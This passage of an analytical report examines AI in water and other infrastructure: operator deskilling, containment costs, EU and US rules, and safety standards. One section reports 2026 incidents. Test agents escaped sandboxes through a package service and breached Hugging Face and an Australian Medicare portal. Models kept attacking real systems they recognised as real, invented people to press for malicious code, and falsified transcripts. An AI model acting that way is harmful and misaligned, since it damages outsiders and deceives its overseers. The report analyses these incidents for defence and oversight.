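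A 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* more directly measured skill loss among AI users. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. Neither study tested plant operators, but both give reason not to assume that operators will keep a skill they once had.

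Operators would therefore have to practise diagnosing faults as well as turning valves. In a simulator, an instructor could switch off the AI without warning, give the crew one false reading, and time how long they take to reach a stable state. If each of 25 operators did this for one shift every three months, the plant would need 100 extra operator shifts a year. Practising on the real plant is more realistic, but it gives up the AI's savings for the day and adds some risk.

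Staff also can't do the AI's work by hand. A four-person team at K-water's Hwaseong works could not calculate thousands of doses a day. They could hold a few cautious fixed doses, which uses more chemicals, and treat less water, which draws on the reservoirs. The company would have to decide in advance how long the town can manage that way. If dozens of works lose the same AI at once, each shift will have to manage without the specialists who would normally come to help.

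## AI agents that crossed network boundaries

The network links that let one supplier's fault stop dozens of plants can also let an AI agent reach computers unrelated to its task. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against outside systems or people. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, and none ran a plant. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

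### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code, the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but it could install software from an internal package service that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to exchange messages and get online.

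Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a group of machines. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. They investigated for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused.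 Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI considers looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

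OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

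Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. More sensors would not have solved that problem, because the company already had the information.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. Its new design puts high-risk agents in virtual machines behind two independent network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. Software also examines agents' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before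 the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it ran this test, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a future one.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent that breached an Australian government website had a task closer to ordinary office work, which was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A flaw in the portal let the agent give instructions to the server without an account. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

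OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the Australian agency that runs the portal rated the impact as low. But the agent was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and neither side noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of past runs. It then waited 29 days before e-mailing an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The portal went offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the agent.

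OpenAI's agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company now promises to tell affected organisations immediately, even if it has only partial information. It is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

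### Tests at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The task was to break into a fictional company and find a flag. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet.

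In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs, and plans continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its testing partners.

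Anthropic regards this as more an operational failure than a training failure, because it had given the models false information. That fairly describes how the runs began, but in all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

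This confusion could be dangerous in a plant. Engineers often test software on a simulated copy of the plant, and an agent that used the same controls for both could operate a real valve while treating it as simulated. Separate accounts for the simulator and the plant, each working only in its own system, would protect against this without relying on the agent's judgement.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people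 to press for its approval, but the human maintainer refused.

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored live. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it. Faulty instructions had made some tasks look impossible, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI is now restricting internet access in these tests, adding live monitoring and checking that each task is solvable.

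### Monterrey and the attacks on industrial controllers

People can also deliberately use AI to attack infrastructure. In early 2026, intruders broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, during a wider campaign against Mexican public bodies. According to a later analysis by Dragos, an industrial security company, the intruders used Claude for much of the technical work and OpenAI's models mainly to process the data they had collected. Claude identified a server that appeared to connect to industrial equipment and recommended it as a target. The intruders tried to log in with likely passwords, failed, and went back to stealing data.

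Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems. The known reason is that the passwords they tried did not work, which is reassuring about that login but is little evidence of how strong the plant's other defences are. If a password had worked, the outcome would have depended on what the server was allowed to do, which the attack never tested.

On 19 August, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 controllers, a common make of PLC. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the attackers search for controllers exposed to the internet, then use AI-generated scripts and tools that resemble legitimate monitoring software. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly studying their targets and refining their methods for later attacks. They call this an "active threat" (Greig,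 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They also say that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time attackers need (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*).

None of these accounts of the advisory attributes physical damage to the AI-assisted campaign. Earlier, in July, attackers targeted more than 100 water systems exposed to the internet. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that they locked operators out and disconnected controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The article does not mention AI. Exposed controllers were already a serious weakness without AI, and cheaper attacks will make it worse. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes a security executive who gives the example of a water utility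 where one person looks after everything from e-mail to the PLCs. Such a utility needs protection that works without constant attention.

### Containment measures and what they cost

Imagine a water company that wants an agent to plan pump repairs and choose pumping times. Each of these measures would limit the agent, and each would also prevent it from doing something useful:

| Measure | What it prevents | Useful work it rules out |
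|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for plant and office | An agent or intruder in the office reaching the pumps directly | Changing pump settings from an office computer |
| One-way data transfer out of the plant | Commands or files entering the plant over that link | Control from the cloud, remote repairs |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Changes to other equipment, and later use of stolen credentials | Unexpected jobs, long jobs without renewed approval |
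| Control of outgoing connections | Contact with outsiders' computers, leaks of data | Web searches, downloads from new suppliers |
| Logging under a distinct AI identity | Confusion between the AI's actions and an operator's | Working through a shared staff account |
| Physical disconnection | All traffic over the cable while it is unplugged | Any remote help from the AI, including warnings |

Separating two networks is harder than it looks because they usually share a system. OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection, but the package service did. The water company would therefore have to trace which systems the agent can reach, and then what each of those systems can reach. If the plant and office networks share a backup server, for example, a fault in that server could connect them.

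A data diode can enforce one-way transfer. A transmitter on the plant side sends light through a fibre to a receiver outside, and there is no equipment to send light back. An AI in the cloud could still use the exported readings to predict pump failures, but it could not adjust the pumps, so Google's cloud-based cooling control would not work through a diode. Software updates would also need another way in. Staff usually check the files and carry them in, and a bad file can enter that way.

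An agent's permissions should cover one job and expire when the job is finished. An agent that chooses pumping times for pump 3 doesn't need permission to change pump 4 or create user accounts. If its credential lasts an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But expiry doesn't help if an agent can get into the system that issues credentials and make itself new ones, as agents did at OpenAI, so the agent must not be able to get into that system.

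The company can limit outgoing connections to a short list of permitted destinations. It would have to check what each destination does with a request, since a permitted service might pass it on to other computers. The list will also frustrate staff when the agent can't open a new supplier's manual. Someone needs to be able to fetch the manual quickly, or staff will be tempted to give the agent access to the whole internet.

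Logging can help people stop an action sooner, but only if the record comes from equipment the agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, making it look as though they had run different commands. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. A pump controller that records who sent each command gives investigators a separate record to compare with the agent's. Older controllers may not be able to do this, so the company might need to put a recording device in front of them.

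Engineers have to plan for what equipment does after the AI controlling it is disconnected. Suppose the AI raises a chlorine dose to treat dirty storm water and an operator then unplugs it. A programmable logic controller (PLC) normally holds its last set point, so the high dose continues after the river clears. Engineers can program the PLC to switch to a cautious default, or to alert an operator, when messages from the AI stop. They should test this by pulling the cable, since disconnection also removes any warnings the AI was providing.

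### Can isolation make an agent safe?

The best argument for isolation is that it doesn't depend on what the agent intends or how clever it is. Without a route from the test computers to the internet, none of the agents could have reached Hugging Face, the Medicare portal or the public software project. A plant owner who gives an AI only exported data removes its direct route to the equipment. This is a strong protection for uses such as failure forecasts, but people can still carry out bad advice, and AISI's agent did try to get a person to approve its code.

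A closed-loop system needs a route to the equipment, because otherwise it can't control anything. Suppose an agent may operate one valve on a 3 km water main, and its only permitted commands are "open" and "close". It has no internet access, its credential covers only this valve, and a separate device records every command. Water flows through the main at 1.5 metres a second. If the valve shuts suddenly, the moving water is brought to a halt and the pressure rises by approximately

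density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed
= 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1.5 m/s = 1.5 million pascals,

or 15 bar. With a normal pressure of 6 bar, the total is 21 bar, which could burst a pipe designed for 16. "Sudden" here means faster than the pressure wave can travel to the far end and back, which takes about six seconds. The agent could therefore burst the main with one permitted command, and every containment measure would have worked as intended.

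A valve motor that takes several minutes to close would prevent this burst. So would an action limit like those used at the cooling plants, but whoever sets it has to know about pressure surges. Isolation can't provide that knowledge, or show whether closing the valve would leave a hospital without water.

A narrow connection is still much better than a broad one. A learned controller that can only send a chlorine set point between 0.5 and 3.0 milligrams per litre, in steps of 0.1, has 26 possible messages, and it is hard to see how it could use them to attack another computer. A general-purpose agent is useful largely because it is flexible, so a company that limits it to the same 26 messages loses most of the reason for choosing it. The company could instead keep the agent outside the plant as an adviser and let the narrower controller operate the equipment.

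### How far the cyber tests apply to plants

The rates in these tests don't show how often an AI agent running a plant would misbehave. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, about 1 in 12. The two organisations used different tasks and internet settings and counted different things, and both had asked the models to break into something. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is the developer's own measurement, but it suggests that a plant agent with ordinary safeguards would misbehave much less often.

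On 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents it couldn't open. It tried, unsuccessfully, to break through the package service to reach them. The Medicare agent also had a research task and no instruction to attack anything. Tasks at a plant are often blocked, for example when a sensor fails or a contractor's password has expired. An agent responsible for keeping the water flowing might look for a way round a lock that a technician has placed on a pump for repairs. None of the incidents tested whether an agent would do this, but a plant owner can test it in a simulator by giving the agent tasks that it can't complete within its permissions and checking whether it stops and reports them.

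It is also uncertain how well agents could damage physical equipment once they reached it. None of the 2026 agent incidents got that far. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated network built around an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The result shows that some models can get through both the office and plant sides of such a network, but a simulation leaves out much of what an attacker would face in a real plant, including mechanical relief valves and operators who notice a strange noise.

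The detection times are a more direct warning. AISI took about three days to notice and OpenAI took 11 days. That was too late for Hugging Face, but there was still time to replace passwords and rebuild servers. The water main in the example could burst within seconds, so a monitor that alerts staff within 30 minutes would help them find the cause but would be too late to prevent the burst.

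## Government guidance and law for operators

A water company's location largely determines whether it has to limit what its AI can reach or prove that it can run without the AI. Cyber security agencies in seven countries have published detailed advice on AI in operational technology (OT), but nobody has to follow it. An EU law enforced through inspections and fines covers only some of the AI in infrastructure, and does not apply to that AI until December 2027.

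### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, the training staff need and who is responsible at each stage of the system's life.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, protect the plant's data and question suppliers.
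3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, regular audits and tests away from the live plant.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, the agencies want owners to check whether established technology would do the job. Their example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Oddly, it omits the risk of missing a failure, which could leave the generator out of service when people need it.

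The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. If one of 200 generators is about to fail, an AI that detects 90% of coming failures but also flags 5% of healthy machines will produce, on average, about 11 false alarms for every correct one. Staff may soon stop checking the alarms.

For closed-loop use, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit, but not ban, active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where an AI updates the control logic, they suggest using thresholds or independent sensor readings to signal when a person should step in. At a water works, the AI might adjust the chlorine set point on its own between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre but need an operator's approval to go outside that range. This is more realistic than having operators approve each of the thousands of daily outputs at Hwaseong. However, it would not have helped in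 Spain in April 2025, when the grid collapsed in 27 seconds, and the agencies themselves warn that problems can escalate before operators notice.

The advice on fallback is firmer. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before that happens. They should also cover possible AI failures in their existing safety procedures and emergency plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

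The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision. Deciding when to shut a valve at high pressure is clearly one, but scheduling the valve's maintenance can also affect safety, because the valve could be stuck when the pressure rises if the work is postponed. It would be safer for the definition to include any decision that can weaken a protection or make it act more often.

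The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly suited to office IT, and the three they list all concern security rather than functional safety. They also acknowledge that auditors may be unable to trace why an AI made a decision, that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. A company could therefore follow all of this advice and still have no recognised certificate to show an inspector.

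### Agents, the NIST profile and "super intelligence"

The Australian Signals Directorate published advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) and four other agencies co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Under this advice, an agent could draft a work order for a water main but probably could not operate the valve.

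In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent, similar to the wholesaler's ordering agent, broad access to payments, e-mail and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done it all. The wholesaler's list of approved bank accounts would block much of this.

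Some of the recommendations would need changes before a plant could use them. The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but if a pump stops while the agent waits for an answer, a town can be left without water. The agencies also suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. Language models often make the same mistakes, so joint approval may add little protection.

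The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson of MIT helped develop. Engineers take each command and ask what happens if the controller omits it, gives it at the wrong moment or ends it too soon. If the command is "start pump 3", omitting it could drain a reservoir, and giving it while a valve is closed could overheat the pump. The questions are the same whether the controller is a person, a programmable logic controller or an AI agent, so STPA is easier to apply to AI than a method that needs a failure rate for every part.

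The advice on agents is for IT and refers readers to the December guidance for OT. But the December guidance mentions agents only briefly, so neither document discusses in detail an agent that operates a plant.

NIST may fill part of this gap. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a critical infrastructure profile, which would adapt NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to that field. It would help operators choose precautions and tell suppliers what they need. The planned topics include deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, and graceful degradation, where a system loses functions gradually instead of all at once. Deterministic behaviour would be difficult for language models with built-in randomness. By 30 September, NIST had not listed a draft among its programme's announcements. The similarly named Cyber AI Profile, the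 subject of NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), is a separate cybersecurity document that has been in preliminary draft since December 2025.

The infrastructure profile may appear under a different name, because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in new reports, websites and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines SI as the same technologies that the law already calls AI, so the term covers even a small model that predicts pump failures. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old term, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that US wording may now diverge from international standards. Operators can avoid confusion by stating in new contracts that both terms mean the same thing.

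### High-risk AI under EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main safety duties on high-risk systems. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or if its use is listed in Annex III. For infrastructure, the annex covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The annex does not name waste-water treatment.

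The Act calls the supplier of an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It also has to show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has to report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

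A water utility would usually be the deployer. It has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to step in, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the utility finds that the system may endanger people, it has to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies.

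The provider of an infrastructure system assesses the system itself and registers it nationally. No outside body has to examine the system before it enters service, though a market surveillance authority can investigate afterwards. Controls at a British nuclear plant are much stronger, because inspectors can refuse consent before operation begins.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Amendments the EU published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready. Systems already in service when the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. Utilities will therefore want to know whether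 routine retraining counts as a significant change.

### A pump trip and a network scheduler

The infrastructure entry depends on the term "safety component", which the Act describes in two places. Article 3(14) covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, in the explanatory introduction, is narrower. It describes components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function, such as those that monitor water pressure, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

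A water company might use one AI system to switch off a pump when the pressure is too high, and another to decide hour by hour which pumps run across the whole network and how full each reservoir should be.

| Test | Pump trip | Network scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfils a safety function (Article 3(14)) | Yes | No |
| Endangers people or property if it fails (Article 3(14)) | Yes | Yes, since it could empty a reservoir or overload a main |
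| Directly protects infrastructure, people or property (Recital 55) | Yes | No |
| The network can function without it (Recital 55) | Yes | Only if the old schedule still works |

The pump trip is a safety component under both the article and the recital. The scheduler is one under the second half of the article's definition, but not under the recital. If authorities follow the recital, the supplier of an AI that controls every pump in town will have none of the extensive legal duties that apply to the supplier of an AI that can stop one pump. In terms of ISO/IEC's usage levels, the recital covers AI inside a safety function but not AI that changes how often the function has to act.

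*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a recital cannot override an article, but that authorities and courts use recitals to interpret the law. The article is also hard to apply to infrastructure, because it defines a component "of a product or of an AI system" and a water network is neither. A court might well use the recital to resolve this difficulty. The scheduler's supplier therefore has a reasonable argument that its product is not high-risk, but the question isn't settled.

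The July amendments probably don't settle it either. They narrow what counts as a safety component, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* places the change in a new Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028. The article's number and start date match the rules for regulated products, not those for infrastructure. Amending laws don't normally change the original law's recitals, so Recital 55 should still read as it did in 2024.

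The European Commission published draft guidelines in May, with practical examples and a part on infrastructure. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes them as intended to help both authorities and companies. They could make national decisions more consistent. But according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

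A system's classification also depends on its intended purpose. A general-purpose agent sold for office work can fall outside the infrastructure category. If a utility then uses that agent to trip pumps, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. These include the technical documentation, which few utilities could write for a language model that another company trained.

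### Food production and securities trading

Neither food production nor securities trading is on the Annex III list. A program that runs a greenhouse, or an agent that orders milk for hospitals, is not high-risk merely because people depend on it. The EU does treat food as critical in NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, and in a companion directive on the resilience of critical services. Both cover large-scale food processing and wholesale distribution.

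AI in food production can still be high-risk as part of a product. For example, a neural network that stops a slicing machine when a hand comes near is a safety component of machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation.

Those requirements protect the worker at the machine, while older laws protect the people who eat the food. These laws prohibit unsafe food, require companies to trace their ingredients, and require food businesses other than farms to base their hygiene procedures on HACCP. Food inspectors enforce them whether a person or an AI sets the pasteuriser's temperature. They don't require anyone to produce enough food, so they would not apply to a cucumber crop that fails because the lamps were too dim.

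The financial uses in Annex III are credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. Trading programs must instead comply with the EU's markets directive, MiFID II, and the order limits in RTS 6, described earlier. A separate regulation prohibits market manipulation. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required financial firms to test their IT systems and report major failures.

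### What is binding and who checks

| Document | Status | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT, and on agents | Advice | Nobody, unless a regulator or customer adopts it |
| NIST's infrastructure profile | Planned advice | Nobody |
| AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | Binding from 2 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk AI | Advice on how to read a binding law | Nobody directly |
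| NIS2 | Binding through national law, mainly for medium and large organisations | National cybersecurity authorities |
| EU food safety and hygiene law | Binding | National and local food inspectors |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Binding | National financial regulators |

Advice can become binding indirectly. A regulator can make it a condition of a licence, and a customer can write it into a contract. After an accident, a court may also ask why a company ignored well-known advice from its own government.

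In the United States, binding rules already apply to much of what an AI does when it runs a water system, though lawmakers wrote them without AI in mind. A waterworks must keep chlorine within legal limits whether a person or an AI sets the dose. Federal law also requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have. Smaller systems are exempt, although they are the least likely to have a specialist who understands the AI.

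### How a small utility could comply

Suppose an EU utility with 12 staff wants AI to schedule its pumps and protect them from high pressure. The simplest choice is to leave the protection to an ordinary pressure switch. The switch needs no training data and isn't AI, so the utility avoids the high-risk duties for that function. It can then buy the scheduler and take these steps, most of which follow the joint guidance:

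1. List every AI component, including those that suppliers have built into pumps and control software, and name someone who can switch each one off.
2. Have the supplier state the scheduler's intended purpose in writing and explain why it is or isn't high-risk.
3. Require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice, to let the utility disable AI features, and to keep the system working without the supplier's cloud.
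4. Keep the old pumping schedule in the PLCs, and run the network on it for one day every three months.
5. Store the AI's inputs and outputs for at least six months, along with a record of pressure trips.

This might take a few days of work at the start and about one day a month afterwards. The third step is probably the hardest, because a large supplier has little reason to change its contract for one small customer. Several utilities could buy together, or use a standard contract from their trade association.

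The utility also can't easily judge the supplier's tests. The supplier of a high-risk system has to document its tests and give customers instructions that include the system's known limits, but if the scheduler isn't classed as high-risk, the utility gets only the information it has negotiated. The Act sets lower maximum fines for smaller companies, but a town-owned utility may not qualify, because the EU's usual definition of a small business excludes most companies in which public bodies hold 25% or more.

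### Should the duties be binding?

One argument for binding rules is that operators don't always bear the harm when their AI fails. Knight Capital's shareholders bore most of the cost of its faulty order router. But a water company saves money every year by skipping its fallback tests, and if the AI fails, much of the harm falls on customers who can't switch to another company. Binding duties on AI suppliers would also give small utilities information that they can't obtain by bargaining.

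Mandatory reporting would also produce evidence about how common failures are. K-water has not published its rates of dosing errors or operator overrides, and Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's e-mail nearly three months later. Regulators can't tell whether such failures are rare if companies are allowed to keep them private.

The US government takes the opposite view. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation and American leadership in AI, and relies on cooperation instead. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release,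 down from 90 in earlier drafts. Early access could help a large power company look for weaknesses, but a utility with 12 staff would struggle to use it.

Other objections are more practical. Lawmakers have to define categories before anyone has much experience of the risks, and a dangerous system, such as the network scheduler, can end up outside them. Companies can't easily comply while technical standards are unfinished, which is why the EU postponed its deadline. Rules can even discourage protection. If an AI that warns of high pressure counts as high-risk, a utility may decide to go without the extra warning. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but a small utility might need a lawyer to find out whether its system qualifies.

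These objections apply mostly to detailed rules about AI technology. They are weaker against a duty to report serious failures, or to show once a year that the plant can run without its AI. An inspector can watch such a test without understanding the model, and lawmakers can require it without deciding whether a scheduler is a safety component. Small utilities can still fairly object that a drill takes their few staff away from repairs and water testing. Regulators could base the frequency of drills on how many people would lose their water, and how soon.

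## Which standards carry over to AI, and which of their assumptions fail

The standards that carry over to AI most easily can be applied without examining the model. A pasteurisation limit for milk, a cap on a broker's orders and a pressure switch on a pump apply to an AI just as they do to a person or a conventional program. Similarly, an inspector can learn a lot about a waterworks by watching it run for a day without its AI. Standards that judge how engineers built the controller carry over much less well, because they call for evidence that engineers can't produce for a neural network, such as a record of the requirement that each piece of code meets.

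### Six assumptions and three kinds of AI

The standards depend on six assumptions to different degrees. Aviation relies on a written specification of the function and on a fixed configuration, so that the version in flight is the one engineers tested. Hazard studies and HACCP plans work only if people can list the hazards. Protection layers need safeguards that the controller can't influence, and a claimed safety integrity level (SIL) needs failure data. British nuclear safety cases need a regulator with access to the evidence.

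| Assumption | Frozen learned controller | Controller that keeps learning | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified function | Partly: the goal and outputs are clear, but nobody wrote the rule that connects them | Partly: the goal stays the same while the way of reaching it changes | Fails: people give it tasks in ordinary language and it chooses the steps |
| Hazards that people can list | Mostly holds: it can change only a few settings | Mostly holds, but new habits can bring new combinations of settings | Fails for the agent's actions, though engineers can still list what would harm the plant |
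| Safeguards it can't influence | Holds if it can write only its own settings | Holds on the same condition, but it may learn to run closer to the limits | Uncertain: agents have got round network barriers, but not a mechanical relief valve |
| Fixed configuration | Holds for the model, while sensors and equipment age | Fails: each update is a new version | Fails in practice: new instructions, documents or tools change what it does |
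| Failure data | Possible for modest claims | Weak: most operating hours belong to earlier versions | Weak: tasks vary, and it may behave differently in a test |
| Regulator with access | Achievable: inspectors can repeat the tests | Achievable if the operator keeps a record of every update | Often missing: a distant developer controls access to the model |

A cap on orders can work for all three because it requires little more than a safeguard that the trading program can't change. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires a specified function and a fixed configuration, and most of its other objectives don't make sense without them. It therefore suits agents badly, whatever job they do.

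An agent's configuration can change even when its weights are frozen. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data a model receives in operation influence its behaviour, as its training data do. For an agent, operational data include e-mails, manuals and its own earlier notes. A supplier also can't prove a general model safe once and let each plant adapt it, because further training makes the earlier proofs obsolete.

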